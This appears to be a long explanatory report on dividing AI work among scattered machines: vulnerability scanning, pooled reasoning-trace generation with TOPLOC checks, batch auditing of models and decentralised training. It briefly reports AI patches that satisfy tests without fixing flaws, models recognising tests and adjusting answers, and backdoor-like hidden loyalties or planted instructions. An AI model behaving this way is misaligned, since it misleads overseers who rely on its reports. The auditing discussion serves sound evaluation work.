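Suppose a model has a 4% chance per run of finding each of half the flaws in a program and no chance of finding the rest. The average is still 2%, so the formula predicts that 100 runs will find 87% of the flaws. They would actually find 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall, and another thousand runs would barely raise that. This example is extreme, but when some flaws are harder to find than others, using the average *p* in the formula always overstates the share that repeated runs will find.

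It takes many runs to tell whether a model is unable to find a flaw or has just been unlucky. For *Needles and haystacks*, the code-scanning company Semgrep gave five models the file containing an OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and tested each model eight times. None produced a completely correct finding. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, picking out the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding in only one. A model with a 2% chance of finding the flaw per run would fail eight times in a row 85% of the time, so the others may just have needed more attempts. Semgrep argues that running an open-weight model ten times can make sense if each run costs a tenth as much, which is true as long as the model can find the flaw at all.

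### Running different models

A pool can also run several models, in the hope that they miss different flaws. A study published by the security company Echo in November 2026 seems to support this. Echo ran two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and one open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The same software directed all three models as they searched the same versions of three widely used open-source projects.

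The three models produced 446 findings. Echo then removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct issues (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Of these, 100 (83%) were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

Echo presents this as evidence that different models find different flaws. But Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, notes that each model ran only once per project, and chance alone could produce the same numbers. If three identical models each had a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, 82% of the issues found would turn up once, 17% twice and 1% three times. For 121 issues, that is about 100, 20 and 1, which is Echo's result. The projects would then contain roughly 290 issues, and the three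 runs together would have missed more than half of them. Running one model three times on the same code would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the choice of model.

Some of the 121 issues were also probably not real. The models rated 55 of the 121 as high or critical, and Echo tested those by trying to exploit them. Smith reports that 31 kept a severe rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work. GLM-5.3, one of the models in the study, wrote the tests. Echo sells a scanner that uses several models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

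Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though. SRLabs, a security consultancy, ran four models on two codebases and found that each was better at different kinds of flaw. Even a much smaller second model found flaws that the first had missed. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes an academic comparison of 11 models on several types of code, in which none was reliably the best.

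If models do have different blind spots, mixing them can help a lot. An example is pairing the model that can find only half the flaws with a second model that can find only the other half, also at 4% per run. The table shows the share of flaws each arrangement would find with the same total number of runs.

| Total runs | 2% chance for every flaw | One model, blind to half | Two models, opposite blind spots |
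|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 87% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 50% | 99.8% |

Mixing models makes almost no difference at ten runs but doubles the result at 300. The gain would be smaller with real models, because they share much of their training data and so miss some of the same flaws.

Owners of scattered machines would tend to run different models because their hardware differs. This variety is useful in a search for flaws, though it is a nuisance when volunteers sort letters, since two models may label the same letter differently. An organiser searching for flaws could send each file to several models before sending it to any of them twice.

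Cheap models also allow more runs. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), which carries Echo's announcement, reports that the search cost about $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos. One Mythos search costs as much as nearly 14 with GLM-5.3, which found some confirmed issues that Mythos missed. However, GLM-5.3 was the worst of the three at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit, so some of the savings on computing would go toward checking its reports.

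### Human review

How much checking people have to do depends on the model and the code. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of findings at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, but the rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised several false alarms.

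Anthropic's models have found possible security flaws much faster than people have reviewed them. When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for open-source projects, on 8 October 2026, its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000. At one hour each, the remaining 23,000 would take one person working full time more than 11 years to review. An hour is probably too little, because outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. At four hours each, the review would take 46 years.

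The number of unreviewed candidates has since grown. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews, which is nearly 9,000 more candidates than in the October announcement but only about 400 more reviews.

The backlog may contain less real work than its size suggests. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and reports that many findings sent to maintainers were duplicates of each other. The reviewing firms confirmed 94.2% of what they checked, but they prioritized the findings that looked most serious, so the rest could easily have a higher rate of false alarms.

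Few people have the skills to review the findings, and all the flaws in one program go to the same handful of maintainers. So although review could in principle be divided like the search, in practice it acts as the serial share in Amdahl's law. Suppose a search takes 1,000 machine-hours and produces 50 candidates, which one maintainer checks at an hour each. The whole job takes 1,050 hours with one machine, 60 hours with a hundred and 51 hours with a thousand, so the last 900 machines save only nine hours.

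OSS Scanner avoids Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by sending unchecked reports to maintainers who sign up for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that this solves Anthropic's problem by moving the checking to the maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

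Machines can do some of the checking. A finding is faster to confirm when it comes with a working demonstration, and Cloudflare's second agent removed a lot of noise by trying to disprove the first agent's findings. People can also reduce the amount of checking by preparing before a scan. Before the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 code repositories over three days in August 2026, volunteers from 75 of its projects wrote down which parts of their software had to be secure and which risks they had already accepted. Scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less and gave maintainers fewer irrelevant findings to read.

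### AI-written patches

Maintainers still have to fix each confirmed flaw without breaking anything else. They had received 5,087 findings and fixed 629 of them, about one in eight, by Anthropic's November count.

Models can also write patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in software that included Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six were made public between late March and mid-May 2026. The researchers varied the instructions and how much the models could test their own work. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did.

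Both models had a low success rate. Often a patch closed some routes to the flaw and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Some patches subtly changed the program's behaviour. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix them. They deliberately picked flaws with complicated fixes, so models may do better on simple ones. The Apache Software Foundation was happier with its results, which came with draft patches that had already been through a separate review. Cloudflare, however, saw a few AI-written patches fix the original flaw but break something else.

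Running the model a hundred times is less useful for writing patches than for finding flaws. When a run finds a flaw, a demonstration can confirm it, so one success in a hundred is enough. A hundred draft patches might well include a good one, but if bad patches also pass the tests, an engineer who knows the code has to identify it.

### Attackers can divide the search too

The main objection to seeing divisible work as an advantage for small owners is that everyone else can divide it too. A thousand volunteers can search a program for flaws, but so can a criminal group with rented servers or a large company with far more chips and a better model. If both sides double their machines, neither gains an advantage over the other.

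Attackers have suitable models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* describes the security company Forescout's tests of 50 models, including open-source and underground ones. In 2026, all of them completed the vulnerability research tasks, and half could produce working attacks on their own. A year earlier, 55% had failed at basic vulnerability research.

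How much this objection matters depends on what the work is for. In some uses, a fixed amount of work is enough whatever anyone else does. Once reporters have read three million pages of the Epstein files, it doesn't matter that the Justice Department could have read them a thousand times. An auditor who tests a benefits system on 10,000 sample cases doesn't need more computers than the ministry that runs it. Other uses, such as defending a network during an attack, require being faster or more thorough than an opponent. In these cases, splitting the work makes both sides faster, but the side with more machines usually gains more.

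Suppose a program contains 50 security flaws, and each run has a 2% chance of finding any given flaw. If a pool of defenders' computers does 100 runs and every flaw found is fixed, about seven remain. An attacker needs only one of those, and has a 76% chance of finding at least one with just ten runs, a tenth of the defenders' computing. But if the pool does 300 runs, there is only about a one-in-nine chance that any of the 50 flaws remain, so even an attacker with a million runs will usually find nothing. Thorough defenders could in principle find and fix every flaw in one version of one program.

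Defenders rarely find every flaw, because developers keep adding code and new models find flaws that older ones couldn't. An attacker's model may also find flaws that the defenders' models miss. Slow repairs matter even more in this example. If the pool finds all 50 flaws but maintainers have fixed only one in eight, 44 are still open.

A stronger model may also give attackers an advantage that extra machines can't match. Other leading models that Cloudflare tried found a fair number of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but they tended to stop before combining several small ones into a serious attack. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise doubts that the available evidence shows a huge jump in finding flaws. When combining flaws, each step depends on the one before, so running a thousand weak models may not make up for lacking a strong one. Defenders don't have to build the whole attack, since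 fixing one of the flaws it depends on can be enough to stop it.

### Scanning first and sharing fixes

Defenders arguably have two advantages over attackers. They can search new code before releasing it, when most attackers haven't started looking. They can also share what they find, so one good patch protects everyone who installs it. Attackers usually keep their discoveries secret from each other and have to repeat the search.

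Companies can extend defenders' head start by giving them access to the strongest models first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes such a policy, along with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. According to daily.dev's summary, the company thinks attackers may benefit more during the transition and defenders in the long run. But Anthropic chooses who gets this help. OSS Scanner looks for established projects with many users or an important role in security, and usually turns away new ones. A pool running open-weight models could scan the projects that don't qualify, without Anthropic's permission.

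Sharing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves users less time to update. Some security teams now aim to install fixes within two hours of a flaw becoming public. Cloudflare's engineers point out that teams that need a day to test a patch can't do this without skipping checks. They recommend also designing systems so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to the rest.

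Using strangers' machines also creates a secrecy problem. The code is public, but the results are sensitive, unlike in a leak investigation, where the documents are sensitive from the start. The owner of the machine that finds a flaw can read the report before the maintainers do. A dishonest volunteer could sell the flaw and tell the organiser that the run found nothing. Repeating the run on another machine probably wouldn't expose the lie, because if each run has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, an honest run would also miss it 98% of the time. Organisers could limit the pool to universities, software foundations and companies they trust, but they would then have fewer machines.

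## Generating and grading model answers in bulk

Volunteers' work is easier to check when they answer a list of questions with an agreed model, because the organiser can test whether that model would have produced the returned text. When volunteers search code for security flaws, the organiser can't easily tell whether someone who reports finding nothing really searched.

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and writes software for running AI on scattered machines, organised a large job of this kind in 2025. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined over three days and produced four million reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is a model's answer together with its working, and developers use these traces to train other models. The questions covered maths, programming, puzzles and strict formatting instructions. No trace depended on another, so the machines could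 work separately.

### How the scheduler works

A program called the orchestrator distributes the work among nodes, each of which is one computer with all its GPUs. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the steps as used in a training project two months before SYNTHETIC-2. For SYNTHETIC-2, the company added a way to group nodes by memory and location.

1. The owner installs a program that checks the node's GPUs, memory, storage and internet connection.
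2. The program sends this description to a directory and waits. The orchestrator reads the directory and sends each new node a signed invitation. Nodes don't learn the orchestrator's address in advance, which makes it harder for an attacker to flood it with requests.
3. The node then sends the orchestrator a short message at regular intervals, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. The orchestrator hands out tasks in its replies, so only nodes that have just been in touch get work.
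4. The orchestrator matches each task to nodes with enough memory. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, takes up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter. It could run on one node with eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB between them, or on two nodes with 640 GB each that shared a single copy.
5. If a node misses too many heartbeats, the orchestrator marks it as dead and gives its work to another. If the node was sharing a model, the orchestrator also breaks up the group. A node that comes back can register again.
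6. The node uploads its finished answers, and other machines check them.

Losing a node wastes little work because the tasks are short. In an earlier dataset, SYNTHETIC-1, the company limited answers to 12,000 tokens. At 30 tokens per second, an answer of that length takes less than seven minutes, which is the most work a lost node can waste on each answer. Downloading the model again can take much longer, nearly an hour and a half for a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits (64 GB) on a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The software therefore keeps the model on the node's disk between tasks.

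Home computers become unavailable more often than servers do. FAR Labs, an Abu Dhabi company that wants to rent idle gaming PCs, stops a job as soon as the PC's owner starts using it. The head of a rival company, Evolving Edge, said its network could lose 100 of 250,000 machines and keep working (Europa Press, *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia*, 2026). That is an easy test, because a network of gaming PCs would lose far more than 0.04% of its machines on an ordinary evening.

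The orchestrator is a bigger weakness than any single node. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that it and the directory run centrally, so a failure in either could stop the whole project. They plan to replace both with a decentralised system.

### Who owned the GPUs

SYNTHETIC-2 included 49 nodes with eight H200s each and 43 nodes with eight H100s each. These 736 data-centre chips made up 59% of the 1,253 GPUs. The other 517 included many RTX 3090s and 4090s, which are gaming cards.

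Counting GPUs understates the data centres' share, because their chips are much more powerful. The 92 large nodes had about 83,000 GB of graphics memory. If all the other GPUs were gaming cards with 24 GB each, together they had about 12,000 GB, or 13% of the total. The published settings for DeepSeek-R1 list only eight-GPU nodes, so home cards probably ran the smaller models.

Some contributors also didn't own their hardware. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), invited people to contribute their own GPUs or to rent some from the company and donate the time. The project is therefore good evidence that many sites can share a large batch of independent tasks, but weak evidence that home computers can replace data centres.

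Larger pools of home computers exist. The rental company Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. If each were as fast as the RTX 5060 Ti that Knoop and Holtmann tested, together they could generate about 25 million tokens per second with an eight-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model many times larger.

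### Checking that the right model ran

Paying people for computing that nobody checks can produce useless work. Pearl, a cryptocurrency network, promised to turn mining into AI work. *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* (Uko, 2026) reports a study's finding that Pearl's miners did no useful AI computing. The network never checked whether the arithmetic came from a real AI job, so miners' GPUs could multiply random numbers instead.

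In a project like SYNTHETIC-2, a dishonest computer owner might save money by running a smaller model than agreed. Running every task on two machines, as volunteer projects usually do, would catch some cheating but double the computing. Two machines running the agreed model can also write different answers, so a mismatch wouldn't prove cheating.

TOPLOC, a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compares the model's internal values instead of its words. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers that it uses to choose the next one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the list has 4,096 numbers. The check works as follows:

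1. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's machine picks out the 128 largest numbers in the list. Rounding mostly affects the small numbers, so the largest should be nearly the same on any honest machine.
2. The machine packs their positions and values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes. A 10,000-token answer needs about 80 kilobytes of fingerprints, whereas the full lists would take up 82 megabytes.
3. A trusted machine runs the agreed model over the finished answer and computes the same numbers. It already has all the tokens, so this takes only a quick prefill.
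4. The trusted machine accepts the answer if at most 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size and the rest match closely.

Ong and colleagues tried this with different software and with both A100s and RTX 4090s. Runs with the correct model and prompt produced at most 28 mismatches out of 128. Using a different model produced at least 125, and even adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67. A limit of 38 mismatches therefore separated the unaltered runs from the altered ones every time.

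In SYNTHETIC-2, checking a result with TOPLOC typically took about 1/25 as much work as redoing it. Checking all four million traces would therefore take about as much work as generating 160,000 more, compared with four million more if everything were run twice. However, TOPLOC needs trusted machines with enough memory to hold the model, whereas an organiser can send a repeated task to another volunteer.

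Spot checks reduce the checking work further. If the organiser checks a random 10% of answers, someone who cheats on 50 of them has a 0.5% chance of going undetected, assuming each check works. The cheat doesn't know which answers the organiser will check, so a penalty that outweighs the savings can deter cheating even when most answers go unchecked.

A mathematical proof would be stronger than a fingerprint but takes far too long to produce. Ong and colleagues calculate that one proof method, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had written a single 2,000-token answer.

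With the first version of TOPLOC, an owner could cheat by having a small model write the answer, then running the large model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. The version in SYNTHETIC-2 prevents this by making the random part of choosing each token reproducible, so the checker can estimate which tokens the agreed model would have picked. Owners could also cheat by choosing easy questions or cutting answers short. In INTELLECT-2, a formula based on each node's address decided which questions it got, and the checker rejected answers that ended where the model was unlikely to stop.

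Prime Intellect reports 37 false alarms in SYNTHETIC-2, or about one in every 108,000 traces. An honest contributor can lose payment because of a false alarm. The company doesn't report how many cheats it caught or missed, so the evidence that TOPLOC detects cheating comes mainly from tests by Ong and colleagues. They found that small edits to a prompt and slight retraining of a model are harder to detect.

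### Checking that the answer is right

A wrong or biased answer passes TOPLOC if the agreed model really produced it.

Prime Intellect uses separate programs to grade the answers. For SYNTHETIC-1, these programs compared maths answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. For open-ended science questions, a second model compared each answer with the most popular one on a question-and-answer website, though that popular answer could be wrong.

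The model was DeepSeek-R1, one of the best open-weight models at the time, but it failed many of the tasks. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), about 900,000 of the two million answers scored well enough for the main training set.

### Testing models from outside

Outsiders can use the same process to test a model. An auditor might ask thousands of questions to find out whether a model treats job applicants differently based on their names, avoids subjects that a government censors, secretly favors its developer or repeats false claims. This is called batch evaluation. The questions are separate and the answers can be collected later, so the work can be split across scattered machines as easily as SYNTHETIC-2 was.

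SYNTHETIC-2 included a batch evaluation. Prime Intellect had three smaller models attempt the tasks that software could grade, and recorded each model's pass rate (the share of its attempts that succeeded) to learn how hard each task was. An auditor could count refusals or insults in the same way.

The number of questions determines how precise the result is. Let *p* be the true share of questions that a model refuses to answer, and let *n* be the number of questions the auditor picks at random. The standard error, which measures how far the result typically lands from the true share by chance, is:

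standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of a measured share is largest when the true share, *p*, is 50%. It is then 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 0.5 points for 10,000. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors of the true share.

| Questions per group | Standard error if *p* is 50% | Standard error if *p* is 5% | Gap between two groups needed to stand out |
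|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 0.07 points | 0.4 points |

The last column gives two standard errors of the difference between two groups when *p* is near 50%. Comparisons need more questions because both groups have random error. Suppose a model refuses 50% of questions that criticise one political party and 47% of those that criticise another. That gap could easily be chance with 1,000 questions about each party, but is very unlikely to be chance with 10,000 about each.

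Asking the same questions again is less useful than asking new ones. If an auditor asks 100 questions 100 times each, the auditor learns from the 10,000 answers precisely how the model handles those questions, but another 100 questions might give a different result.

Asking more questions also doesn't correct for an inaccurate grader. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are slanted, and the grading program misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones. It will flag about 13.5% of answers as slanted, however many it grades. People can estimate this error by grading a random sample by hand.

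Hidden loyalties, which Forethought worries about, are harder to test for. If 10,000 random questions reveal no sign of one, the auditor can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 0.03% of similar questions. But a developer could train a model to show its loyalty only after a particular phrase, and random questions probably wouldn't contain it. A pool of machines could try many more phrases, but someone would still have to think of the right kind of phrase.

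If an auditor asked a model with eight billion parameters 10,000 questions, and the answers averaged 500 tokens, one RTX 5090 would finish in about 50 minutes at the speed Knoop and Holtmann measured. A single test of this size doesn't need a pool, but bigger surveys can use one. Testing 20 such models in ten languages, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, would take the same card about 69 days, while a hundred cards would take less than 17 hours.

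### When the machines differ

Using many kinds of machine can make a comparison unreliable. But rounding differences between chips and software versions are mostly tiny and not biased in any direction, so they should largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

Compression is a bigger problem because it can shift the answers in one direction. Suppose a 4-bit copy of a model refuses questions three percentage points more often than the 8-bit copy. If gaming PCs run the 4-bit copy on the French questions and university servers run the 8-bit copy on the English ones, the auditor will find a bias against French speakers that neither copy has.

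The simplest solution is for every machine to run exactly the same version. If that isn't possible, the organiser can send both halves of each comparison to the same machine, or assign questions at random. TOPLOC can help enforce the agreed version, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs and think it may be too small when the hardware also differs. Results from a compressed copy also may not apply to the full model that a bank or ministry uses.

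### Closed models

A pool can run an open-weight model but not a closed one, because the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers. Auditors of a closed model can only send questions to the developer's service and grade the replies. They can divide the grading among many machines, but the developer decides how many questions to accept and can change the model during the test. The developer may also recognise the test and adjust the answers.

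Outsiders can't use TOPLOC here because the checker needs the model's parameters, but they could use it to check companies that host open-weight models. Such a company might secretly compress the model to save money or add hidden instructions. Two of the hidden instructions that Ong and colleagues detected told a model to advertise a vitamin supplement and to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty. If hosts published fingerprints with their answers, anyone able to run the model could check for such changes.

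### Cost compared with a data centre

A home graphics card can work on many questions at once, but long answers soon fill its memory, so data centres can run larger batches. With Llama 3.1 8B, the KV cache for a 10,000-token answer takes up about 1.3 GB. A 24 GB card with a 4-bit copy of the model has room for about 14 such answers, while an H200 data-centre card has room for about 100.

Commercial prices have also fallen quickly. One index of token prices dropped from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). Customers switched to cheaper models, and the leading companies cut their prices. OpenAI reduced the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% (Fortune, 2026). Jobs that can wait may cost even less. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced half-price processing for requests that can take up to 24 hours.

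Electricity costs very little on a good gaming card. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the RTX 5090 in the Epstein example would use less than one cent of electricity per million tokens written. The desktop that Yune and colleagues tested, which runs the model on an ordinary processor, would use about $2.08 of electricity to write a million tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model. In *Darkbloom* (May 2026), eli5defi put the price of a model that size at $1.56 per million tokens from cloud services and $0.78 from Darkbloom, a network that rents idle Macs. Either option would cost the desktop's owner less than the electricity to run the model on the desktop.

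Renting out idle computers has become less profitable as prices have fallen. The same newsletter, which was promoting Darkbloom, projected that a powerful MacBook could earn about $287 a month, or $9.50 a day. By October, earnings were down to $1.23 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*. A researcher at Eigen Labs, which developed Darkbloom, blamed competition from data centres, saying their output per Nvidia cluster had risen about twentyfold that year. A gaming card drawing 350 watts all day would use $1.26 of electricity, so it would have to earn more than those Macs to break even.

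Europa Press reports that FAR Labs forecasts a modest $4.41 a month, which the company says could be up to 233% above the cost of electricity. Nobody has yet tested that figure at scale.

Donated computing can still be cheap for an auditor. The survey of 20 models would produce ten billion tokens, using about $80 of electricity on volunteers' RTX 5090s. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists a typical data-centre price of $0.14 per million output tokens for GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model. At that price the survey would cost $1,400, or $700 with a 50% discount for accepting delayed results. But recruiting a hundred volunteers and checking their work could easily take more than $1,400 worth of someone's time.

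Cost is therefore a weak reason to build a pool for this kind of testing. Control is a better reason, because an auditor who has downloaded a model can repeat the test on the same version years later. Computer owners may also want something other than money. Belshaw's *An AI (compute) cooperative* describes co/core, whose members run AI for each other and earn one unit of computing for each unit they provide. Falling token prices matter less to these members because they earn computing rather than money.

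## Training a model on scattered machines

All the pools described so far run models that somebody else trained. If Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies stopped releasing open-weight models, the existing copies would keep working but would gradually become outdated. They would lack information about recent events, and volunteers using them to look for security flaws might face attackers with newer models. Outsiders would have to train an independent model themselves to keep it up to date.

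Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train the model further on particular skills. Scattered machines can easily do some of this work, but pretraining a single large model is much harder to divide among them.

### Why the machines wait for each other

In each step of pretraining, the machines take a batch of text, measure how wrong the model's predictions are, and calculate a small correction to every parameter. A thousand machines can share a step by each taking a thousandth of the batch. But the steps have to run in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one corrected. The software therefore has to combine all the machines' corrections before the next step can start.

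A whole step can take less than a second inside a data centre, but exchanging the corrections over home connections takes far longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters that needs about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving the corrections over a 60-megabit-per-second connection would take about eight days per step, so the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

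A machine that drops out also holds up all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and that unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta could manage restarting from a saved copy every few hours, but if volunteers left every few minutes, the machines would spend most of their time restarting.

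Some training jobs avoid these problems because they consist of many separate runs. A hundred local archives could each fine-tune a small model (train it a little further) on their own clerks' handwriting without waiting for the others. Developers also compare settings by training small models before committing to a big one. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, trained four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters before starting one with 535 billion. The team found a sign of instability in the small runs and fixed it in time, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Different sites could do runs like these at the same time, as long as each had enough memory, since training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

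### INTELLECT-2 and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also be split, though less completely. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, don't depend on each other.

In INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, Prime Intellect used this method on QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning. The work went as follows:

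1. Scattered workers downloaded the model and attempted maths and programming problems. Each training step used 4,096 rollouts, made up of 16 attempts at each of 256 problems.
2. Software gave each attempt 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty for missing a requested length.
3. Trusted machines checked a sample of the rollouts with TOPLOC.
4. A central cluster compared the 16 attempts at each problem and updated the model. If all 16 scored the same, there was nothing to learn from the comparison, so the system discarded them and collected more.
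5. Relay servers sent the new parameters back to the workers.

The workers did about 82% of the computing, and the central cluster did the rest. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the workers' share to rise, because harder problems take more failed attempts for each useful success. But the project still needed a cluster that could hold and update the whole model.

Sending the new parameters, a 62 GB file, to the workers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Workers then needed another 22 minutes to produce enough checked rollouts for a step in the run with shorter answers, and the central cluster took about 22 minutes to learn from them. Running these stages in sequence would have taken 58 minutes per step. Prime Intellect overlapped them, so the cluster was rarely idle.

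Overlapping means workers use slightly outdated parameters. In INTELLECT-2, the rollouts came from a version of the model at least two steps old. Each step included eight updates, so the model had changed at least 16 times since then. This does little harm if the versions are similar, because a correct proof is still correct when an older version wrote it. But if they differ too much, the rollouts show the old model's mistakes instead of the current one's.

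Jaghouar and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its scores rose as fast with rollouts up to four steps old as with no delay. They don't report results for longer delays, so the test doesn't show how much delay it takes to harm learning. A larger model might also be more sensitive to delay. The 32-billion-parameter models were less stable in training than small ones, although delay may not have been the reason.

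A limit of four steps would already be tight for home connections. A 100-megabit connection needs nearly an hour and a half to download the model, and the cluster would finish roughly three more steps in that time. The worker would also need several gaming cards to hold the model at 16 bits.

The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
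|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 questions a year, so the largest gain is worth less than one question. The model also didn't learn to keep its answers to the requested length. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to QwQ-32B's earlier training and suggests that a better starting model or better problems would help.

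That explanation is plausible, but the run did not settle whether outsiders can improve a model much this way. It did show that scattered workers can produce rollouts fast enough to keep a training cluster busy. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect later did a larger run, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Pretraining with fewer exchanges

Reinforcement learning needs a reasonably good model to start from. If the available models became too outdated, outsiders would have to pretrain a new one and handle the exchange of data between machines at every training step.

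A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on different text, for many steps. Each site then works out how much its parameters have changed in total. The sites average those changes, apply the average to the copy they started from, and begin another round:

new parameters = old parameters + average change

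If sites train alone for 500 steps at a time, they exchange data 500 times less often than if they did so after every step. In Epoch AI's example, this would reduce communication time from 5,000 years to about ten.

The result differs slightly from ordinary training because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in performance with 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, training on 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computing as training in one place.

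Later methods also make each exchange smaller. SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes. In its biggest run, it sent 64 out of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The software saves what it leaves out and adds it to the next round, so small changes that persist eventually get sent.

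That run produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe it as the largest pretraining run of its kind. SparseLoCo compressed the data each site sent per round from about 288 GB to about 2 GB. Sites trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter run from 2024.

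Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, so the organisers had to guard against useless or copied work. A program tested each participant's update on their assigned text and on other text. Participants whose updates improved predictions more on the other text got a negative score, because they had probably not done the assigned work.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including one of common sense, where it scored 84.3% to Covenant's 80.6%. The scores don't show how much scattering the work affected the results, because the two models learned from different text and Llama 2 came out in 2023, nearly three years before Covenant-72B.

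"Suitable hardware" meant at least eight B200s (Nvidia data-centre chips), because each site had to hold a complete copy of the model. At most 20 participants contributed to any one round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. Covenant-72B therefore shows that a few dozen well-equipped owners can pretrain a model together, but it provides little evidence about whether people with gaming PCs could.

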